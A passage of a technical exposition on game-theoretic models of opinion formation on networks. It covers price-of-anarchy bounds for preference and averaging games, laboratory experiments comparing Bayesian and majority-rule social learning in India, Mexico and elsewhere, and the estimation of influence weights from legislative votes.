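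The ratio rises and falls because the number of neighbours is always a whole number. Suppose that, in an optimal state, an agent shows the option it does not prefer, and that k more of its neighbours show that option than its preferred one. The agent wants to switch back if k is below the second column, and switching raises the social cost if k is above the third. The optimum can therefore be unstable only if a whole number lies strictly between the two columns. There is no such number at α = 1/2 or α = 2/3, but there always is one above 2/3. Between 1/2 and 2/3, agents behave the same way for every α, but giving up its preference costs an agent more as α grows, so the loss from its refusal shrinks.

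The worst networks are stars in which the centre prefers one option and ⌈α/(1 − α) − 1⌉ outer agents prefer the other. In the optimum, the centre adopts the outer agents' option at a cost of α, but it would then lower its own cost by switching back. At α = 0.6, the star has one outer agent and is the pair A and B. At α = 0.9, it has eight, and the equilibrium has a cost of 1.6, compared with 0.9 for the optimum.

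To show that no network does worse, Chierichetti and colleagues start from an optimal state and let agents move in the up-then-down order. The social cost can rise only when agents return to a preference they gave up in the optimum. Each such agent was adding α to the social cost, and its move replaces that α with at most 2(1 − α) · ⌈α/(1 − α) − 1⌉. Dividing this bound by α gives the formula.

Ferraioli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for weighted links. In their game, giving up a private belief adds at most 1 to an agent's cost, and they prove that every optimal state is an equilibrium if all influence weights are whole numbers. With fractional weights, the price of stability can be close to 2. Their example is a star with n outer agents and links of weight 1/n, where the centre and one outer agent have belief 0 and the other outer agents have belief 1.

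With n = 10, the social cost is lowest when the centre shows 1 and everyone else follows their belief. The centre adds 1 by going against its belief, and its disagreement with one outer agent adds 2 × 0.1, for a total of 1.2. But the centre's neighbours favour 1 by only 0.9 to 0.1, which isn't enough to outweigh its belief, so it switches to 0. It then disagrees with nine neighbours, and the social cost is 1.8. This is the only equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.8/1.2 = 1.5. With n = 100, the social cost is 1.98 at equilibrium and 1.02 at its lowest, so the price of stability is 1.94.

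Multiplying every cost in the first star by ten would make the link weights whole numbers without changing anyone's choice or the ratio. But the cost of giving up a belief would then be 10, and the theorem covers only games where that cost is at most 1. So whether the theorem applies depends on the size of the weights relative to the cost of giving up a belief, and a modeller can't make it apply by changing the units.

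### When agreement is the worse outcome

In the two triangles with w = 1 and α = 0.6, agents 1, 2 and 3 prefer opinion 1 and the others prefer 0. As shown earlier, this game has three equilibria. In the split, everyone shows their preferred opinion and the only neighbours who disagree are agents 3 and 4, so the social cost is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. In either consensus, nobody disagrees, but three agents give up their preference, so the social cost is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

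The split is also the optimum, since the social cost is at least 2.2 if exactly one agent gives up its preference and at least 1.2 if two or more do. The price of stability is therefore 1, and the price of anarchy is 1.8/0.8 = 2.25. A planner who only maximized the number of agreeing links would choose one of the two worst equilibria.

Consensus has a cost of 3α and the split has a cost of 2(1 − α), so the two are equal at α = 0.4. When preferences matter less than this, the split is the worse equilibrium. In the basic model, where α = 0, the split has a cost of 2 and consensus has a cost of 0.

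### Counting agreements instead

Auletta and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on robustness, object that these ratios depend on an arbitrary choice, because we could reward agents for agreements instead of penalising them for disagreements. An agent then earns α for showing its preferred option and (1 − α) for each neighbour who agrees with it. Each agent's best responses stay the same, so the equilibria do too. The total reward, called the social welfare, is the constant α · n + 2(1 − α) · m minus the social cost, where n is the number of agents and m is the number of links.

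| Example with α = 0.6 | Social cost: equilibrium against optimum | Social welfare: optimum against equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents who prefer 0 and all show 1 | 1.8 against 0 (unbounded) | 4.2 against 2.4 (1.75) |
| A and B | 0.8 against 0.6 (1.33) | 1.4 against 1.2 (1.17) |
| Two triangles, consensus | 1.8 against 0.8 (2.25) | 8.4 against 7.4 (1.14) |

Under this measure, the price of anarchy is never more than 2. An agent's rewards for showing 0 and for showing 1 add up to the most it could get, so the larger reward is at least half of that maximum, and in an equilibrium every agent gets the larger one. The price of stability also falls, to at most 3/2 when α is close to 1.

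The objection is a strong reason not to treat the ratios as measures of how badly groups do, because an unbounded price of anarchy partly reflects division by an optimum whose cost is zero. But subtracting every cost from the same constant doesn't change which of two states is better, or by how much, so the optimum is the same state under both measures and consensus is still 1.0 worse than the split in the two triangles. For the same reason, the price of stability is still 1 when α is at most 1/2 or equal to 2/3. The price of anarchy also remains unbounded if we judge a state by its worst-off agent's cost instead of the total.

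Changing what the agents minimise can change the equilibria. *Local Aggregation in Preference Games* (Fanelli and Fotakis, 2020) studies agents who see only a summary of their neighbours' opinions, such as a poll. With two options, a neighbourhood's majority opinion then counts once, however many neighbours hold it. When α exceeds 1/2, everyone shows their preferred option, and the price of anarchy is bounded. For positive α up to 1/2, it can still be unbounded. Caragiannis and colleagues instead let agents choose any position on a line and minimise the largest of their distances from their own belief and from their k nearest neighbours' opinions. There, even the price of stability can grow in proportion to k.

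### The averaging game

In the averaging game, where agents can choose any opinion on a scale, the price of anarchy is at most 9/8 if influence is symmetric. Bindel and colleagues show that three agents in a row reach this bound when their private beliefs are 0, 1/2 and 1 and all weights are 1.

| | Opinions | Social cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 3/8 |
| Optimum | 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 | 1/3 |

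The outer agents move towards the middle, but less than would be best for the group, because they ignore the cost that their remaining distance imposes on the middle agent. B does not give way to A for the same reason, but here the group's cost is only an eighth above the optimum.

To prove the general limit, Bindel and colleagues break the agents' private beliefs down into independent patterns of disagreement, the eigenvectors of the network's Laplacian matrix. Each pattern has a number λ ≥ 0, and its cost in equilibrium divided by its cost at the optimum is

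(λ + 1)(λ + 4)/(λ + 2)².

This is largest at λ = 2, where it equals 18/16 = 9/8. Since the total cost is a sum over the patterns, the overall ratio can't be higher than the largest ratio for any single pattern.

The averaging game also has only one equilibrium, which rules out false consensus. If everyone believes 0 and shows 1, each agent gains by moving part of the way towards 0. That lowers the others' cost of moving further, and this continues until everyone is at 0. With only two options, an agent has to move the whole way at once, so the group can stay at 1 forever under the same squared costs.

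*How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to other costs and to opinions on several related topics. For squared distances, the worst case is still 9/8. It falls to about 1.09 for cubed distances, but it is at least 2/(e · ln 2), or about 1.06, for every convex cost function. A cost is convex if each further step away adds at least as much to it as the step before. Without convexity, the price of anarchy can be unbounded even on a continuous scale.

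One-sided influence has the same effect in the averaging game. Suppose 100 followers with belief 0 each listen to a celebrity with belief 1, who listens to nobody. Every follower settles at 1/2 and has a cost of 1/2, for a total of 50. If the celebrity moved to 0, its own cost would be 1 and the followers' costs would fall to 0. If the celebrity instead starts listening to just one follower, it settles at 2/3 and the followers at 1/3, and the followers' total cost falls to about 22.

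## Testing the rule on human choices

A person who follows the weighted majority usually makes the same choice as someone using another rule. If eight of nine neighbours show 1, almost any sensible rule recommends 1, so we learn little about which rule people use by watching them side with large majorities. Data can separate the rules when a fully rational (Bayesian) agent would draw a different conclusion from the same displays than the weighted majority rule does, or when the two sides are so close in weight that the choice depends on how much a single neighbour counts.

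### Where the rules disagree

Suppose nine people want to find out whether the answer to a question is 0 or 1. Each has a private signal that is correct with probability 5/7, and they guess repeatedly while watching their neighbours' guesses. Agents 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle. Agent 3 is also linked to agents 4 and 5, each of whom has two further neighbours with no other links. The true answer is 1, and only the three agents in the triangle have wrong signals.

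Majority followers and Bayesians behave identically in the first two rounds. In the first they show their private signal, and in the second they show the majority of the signals they have seen. Agent 3, who has seen three 0s and two 1s, therefore shows 0 in the second round.

In the third round, a majority follower in agent 3's position again counts three 0s against two 1s and stays at 0, as it will in every later round. A Bayesian in the same position notices that agent 4 kept its guess of 1. Agent 4 had seen agent 3's 0 and would have switched if its two other neighbours had also shown 0. They therefore didn't both show 0, which is 1.875 times more likely if the true answer is 1 than if it is 0. Agent 5's guess is equally informative. The two guesses together multiply the odds in favour of 1 by about 3.5, while the one extra 0 divides them by 2.5. Agent 3 now gives answer 1 a probability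 of 58% and switches. Agents 1 and 2 copy agent 3 a round later because it sees more than they do.

The majority rule fails here because of the double-counting described earlier. The second-round guesses of agents 1 and 2 rest on private signals that agent 3 already knows. Agent 4's second-round guess contains information about two agents whom agent 3 does not observe, but it still counts as one vote.

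Close contests matter for estimating weights. An agent who gives three neighbours weights of 5, 2 and 2 chooses differently from one who weights them equally only when the first neighbour disagrees with both of the others, so other observations can't be used to distinguish the two weightings.

### An experiment in India and Mexico

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, looked for choices that distinguish majority followers from Bayesians. They ran their experiment in 2011 with 665 people in 19 villages in Karnataka, India, and in 2017 with 350 students at ITAM, a university in Mexico City.

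Players in groups of seven played three games, each on a different network. The experimenters showed them two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue ones and the other with the numbers reversed, and picked one at random. Each player privately saw one ball from that bag, then guessed which bag it was. From the second round on, players received sheets showing their neighbours' earlier guesses. They also had a map of the whole network. After each round, the game was randomly continued or ended, and games lasted six rounds on average. The experimenters paid for accuracy in one randomly chosen round. In India, the payment for a correct guess plus the participation fee came to just under a day's wage.

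Players therefore had no reason to agree with anyone for its own sake. The experiment tests the majority rule as a way of learning a fact when a better way exists. It doesn't test whether people best-respond in a game where they want to match their neighbours.

The paper calls the majority followers in its model DeGroot agents. They count their own latest guess as one vote alongside their neighbours' and keep that guess if the vote is tied. The table shows how often players made the choice this rule implies when Bayesian players would have chosen differently.

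| Behaviour that fits the majority rule but not Bayesian reasoning | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A tightly knit group that agrees on a wrong answer sticks to it | 94.6% of 74 cases | 30.3% of 33 |
| A player doesn't copy a neighbour who sees everything the player sees and more | 82.9% of 140 | 54.5% of 112 |
| A player who could work out which answer most private signals favoured changes their guess anyway | 94.5% of 73 | 60.0% of 35 |
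| A player reacts to a neighbour who has nothing new to tell them | 93.1% of 159 | 61.4% of 57 |

The villagers' choices fit the majority rule well. The students did a mixture of both.

To turn such patterns into a single number, Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate the share π of players who are Bayesian:

1. Each player is Bayesian with probability π and a majority follower otherwise. Bayesian players know π but not who is of which type.
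2. For a given π, the private signals and each of the 128 ways of assigning types to seven players, the model prescribes a guess for every player in every round.
3. Players depart from the prescribed guess with probability ε. Both types should make the same guess in round 2, so mistakes in that round reveal ε, which is about 13% in both countries.
4. The estimate of π is the value that makes the guesses from round 3 onwards most likely.

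The estimated share of Bayesians is 10% among the villagers (standard error 13 percentage points) and 50% among the students (standard error 18 points). A second method, which predicts each guess from what that player had seen, gives 10% and 40%.

These estimates are rough. The villagers' share is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a 95% interval for the students' share runs from about 14% to 86%. The gap between the two shares is less than two standard errors, so the estimates alone don't establish that the groups differ. The raw patterns are better evidence of a difference, since the gap in the first row of the table is more than four standard errors.

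The model also assumes that Bayesian players ignore the possibility of mistakes, although people make them 13% of the time. After a mistake, a Bayesian may see a guess that should be impossible, and by round 4 this had happened in 58% of sessions. The second method therefore uses only the first three rounds. Letting players allow for one another's mistakes is computationally infeasible. If the simplest all-Bayesian model took a second to compute, the version with mistakes would take 377 million years.

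### The 2024 comment

*A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) corrects a proposition in the original paper, that when all players are Bayesian, a player should always copy the previous guess of a neighbour who sees everything the player sees and more. The proposition can fail because copying takes a round, during which the player may learn the same information from someone else.

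In the first counterexample, agent 1 is a neighbour of both agent 3, who is better informed, and agent 5. Agent 5 keeps its guess of 1, which reveals that at least three of its four other neighbours had private signals of 1. Agents 1 and 3 learn this at the same time. Agent 1 should now guess 1, which has a 59% chance of being correct, but copying agent 3's previous guess would mean guessing 0. According to the corrected proposition, copying a neighbour is optimal when that neighbour is better informed than the player and all the player's other neighbours.

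The correction changes the advice for only one position in the experiment's three networks. Agranov and colleagues say that it leaves the original paper's estimates and all its other results intact, so Chandrasekhar and colleagues had little to defend. The same three critics posed a more serious challenge two years later, when they published a larger experiment.

### Groups that lock in a wrong answer

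Chandrasekhar and colleagues call the groups in the first row of the table clans. A clan has at least two members, and each member has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. With equal weights, a clan is exactly a cohesive set.

Once all members of a clan of majority followers agree, outsiders can never outvote any of them, so they never change their answer. This holds regardless of the order in which people update their answers and whether the shared answer is right.

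The paper's *Online Appendix* adds a converse, that anyone stuck on a wrong answer belongs to a clan whose members are all stuck on it. This fails when there are ties. If someone's only neighbour disagrees with them, the vote is tied and they keep their own guess, so they can stay wrong forever even if the neighbour is right.

### When a large group finds the truth

Clans matter most in large networks, where there is plenty of information but it may not reach everyone. If nobody has more than a fixed number of neighbours, nearly everyone ends up with the right answer, whether people are all Bayesian or all average their neighbours' exact beliefs. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) summarises Golub and Jackson's general result that averaging leads a large network to precise estimates as long as nobody's position is too prominent.

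Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that yes-or-no guesses don't follow this pattern. If some people follow the majority and a fixed share of the population belongs to clans of limited size, a fixed share stays wrong however large the network is. A triangle that forms a clan is stuck on the wrong answer from the first round if its members are all majority followers with wrong private signals. With 90% majority followers and signals that are right with probability 5/7, this has a probability of (0.9 × 2/7)³, or about 1.7%, which doesn't shrink as the network grows. The true share of clans that get stuck is higher, since others agree on the wrong answer later.

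Averaging escapes the trap because a small change in one person's belief slightly shifts the neighbours' beliefs, whereas a yes-or-no guess hides the change. Finer guesses help. When people can report four levels of belief (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1), the proof in the appendix requires groups whose members have at least three times as many links inside the group as outside it.

Majority followers seem to get stuck on the wrong answer often in real networks. The *Supplement to "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (2020) simulates majority followers on the actual social networks of 75 villages in Karnataka, with private signals that are right 60% of the time. On average, between 20% and 25% of households get stuck on the wrong answer, and in some villages over 45% do. About 30% of the households that start with a wrong signal never recover. They make up about 12% of all households, so roughly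 half of the households that end up wrong must have started with the right signal.

Networks without such pockets do better. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite Feldman and co-authors (2014), who let one randomly chosen person at a time adopt the majority guess. Large groups then find the truth if the network is expansive enough, meaning that every sizeable group has many links to the rest. Taking turns helps partly because the first people to revise still see raw private signals. If seven neighbours are each right with probability 5/7, their majority is right 89% of the time. In an expansive network, these better guesses reach people who haven't yet counted the signals behind them, whereas in a clustered network they mostly return to the people they came from.

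Early guesses can also mislead a group. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) studies people who each guess once, in order, and treat earlier guesses as independent. They double-count the first few guesses and so give them too much influence, and the group may settle on the wrong answer or stay divided. More links make the double-counting worse. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) found that more links reduced late movers' accuracy in practice. Someone relying only on their private signal would be right 69% of the time. Late movers beat this by 8.7 percentage points when each person saw about a quarter of the earlier guesses, but only by 4.1 points when they saw about three quarters.

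### Reluctance to switch

Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, put groups of 18 on seven networks and gave each player a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Most players were students at universities in the United States and Israel. A game normally ended when nobody had changed their guess for three rounds.

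In the second round, the majority rule and Bayesian reasoning lead to the same choice, but people often chose differently. Players whose first guess matched the local majority nearly always kept it. Players in the local minority should have switched, but only 62% did in the complete network, where everyone sees everyone, and as few as 31% did in some positions on other networks. Players were more likely to switch when the evidence against their first guess was stronger.

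The lock-in result was no more accurate as an exact prediction. Agranov and colleagues looked at players whose links were all inside a clique, a group whose members are all linked to each other. Under the majority rule, these players should adopt the clique's first-round majority opinion in round 2 and never leave it. Players who already held that opinion did this 96% of the time, but those who had to switch did it only 50% of the time. The evidence gave better support to a weaker consequence, that separate cliques have trouble learning from each other. Groups made of two cliques often failed when the private signals in one clique favoured a different answer from those in the other.

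A natural fix is to give people a large self-weight, so that each person switches only when the opposing majority reaches a fixed threshold. For 398 players, Agranov and colleagues could compare the largest opposing majority the player had resisted with the smallest that had made the player switch. A fixed threshold requires the second number to be larger, which was true for only 65 players (16%). The test is strict, because a single slip in ten games can make a player with a threshold fail it. The result is therefore strong evidence against an exact threshold but weaker evidence against a noisy one, such as the logit rule with self-weight added.

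Two other findings are harder to reconcile with any fixed weights:

- **People looked for signs that a neighbour was listening.** Some players had a single, better-connected neighbour. When the two disagreed, these players copied the neighbour more often if it had changed its own guess between the first two rounds, by about 11 percentage points.
- **People gave extra credit to well-informed neighbours.** Among 462 third-round choices where both models made a clear prediction, players switched 5% of the time when only the majority rule called for it and 33% when only Bayesian reasoning did.

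The second finding suggests that the students in this experiment understood something about who knew what, as some of the Mexican students did. But even when both models predicted a switch, only 42% switched, so a mixture of Bayesians and majority followers doesn't fit these players either.

The experiment also included 1,287 second-round decisions in which the player's own guess and the neighbours' guesses were evenly split. Players repeated their first guess in 75% of these ties. That is halfway between the basic model's assumption that agents always keep their opinion in a tie and a coin toss, under which they would keep it half the time.

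In the other experiments that Agranov and colleagues review, neither the Bayesian model nor the majority rule is consistently better. With three players, Choi, Gale and Kariv found that a Bayesian model with random mistakes fitted well. With seven, Grimm and Mengel found that the majority rule predicted individuals better, especially when it gave extra weight to a player's own guess. With forty, Choi and co-authors found that a majority-type rule fitted much better than the Bayesian one. People may reason through a small network and resort to counting guesses in a large one, but these experiments also differ in their networks and in what players knew about them.

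### Estimating weights from votes

Outside the laboratory, we often see only people's final choices, without the network and private signals that an experimenter knows. Irfan and Ortiz study votes in the US Supreme Court and the Senate this way, looking for the weights and thresholds of an influence game that make the recorded votes equilibria. In this game, weights can be negative and each agent has a threshold.

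A game can fit the votes perfectly and still predict nothing. If every weight and threshold is zero, everybody is always indifferent, so every possible vote is an equilibrium. *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Honorio and Ortiz, 2015) therefore assumes that a vote is an equilibrium with some probability q, and that all equilibria are equally likely. A game then scores well if it has few equilibria and most of the observed votes are among them.

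For example, nine justices can vote in 512 ways. Suppose one game has 16 equilibria that include 80% of the recorded votes, and another has 128 that include 90%. Each equilibrium then has a probability of 0.8/16 = 5% in the first game and 0.9/128 = 0.7% in the second. The first game makes the record as a whole more likely, although its equilibria include fewer of the votes.

Counting equilibria is hard, so Honorio and Ortiz prove that most influence games have few of them and concentrate on fitting the votes. In effect, they predict each senator's vote from the other senators' votes. In Senate records, they find that influence is stronger within parties than between them. Irfan and Ortiz find that a small set of senators is enough to distinguish a chosen equilibrium from all the others.

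The estimated weights need careful interpretation because different weights can produce the same choices. An agent who gives three neighbours weights of 3, 2 and 2 always makes the same choices as one who gives them 1, 1 and 1, since any two neighbours outvote the third. No amount of data on that agent's choices would show that the first neighbour has a larger weight.

If we see only equilibria, we can't always tell apart agents who respond differently. In the two triangles, every positive link weight below 2 gives the same four equilibria, so we couldn't distinguish a link of 0.1 from one of 1.9 by looking at the votes. We also can't always recover the direction of influence. Three agents who all influence one another have only the two consensus equilibria, and so do three agents in a one-way ring. If three justices always vote together, we can't infer from their votes who follows whom.

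Another problem is that people can vote alike without influencing each other. Two senators from farming states may both support every farm bill for their own reasons. A model with one fixed threshold per senator can't represent a leaning that changes from bill to bill, so fitting it to their votes will tend to produce a positive weight between them. Party loyalty has the same effect on a larger scale. The claim that a few senators could determine the outcome is about what would happen if they changed their votes, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that the weights measure influence. Researchers could test that assumption by looking at cases where something unrelated to the bill changed one senator's vote.

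### Medians and averages

Mei and colleagues compare the weighted median with averaging on data from an online experiment in which people estimated quantities, saw other participants' answers and then revised their own. The median predicted the revised answers more accurately than the average.

This indirectly supports the majority rule, since a median amounts to a majority vote at each point on the scale. It also suggests that the penalty for disagreement grows less steeply with distance than averaging assumes, which yes-or-no choices can't show. But the participants were estimating facts, like the players in the other experiments, and a person may discount an extreme estimate simply because it is probably wrong.
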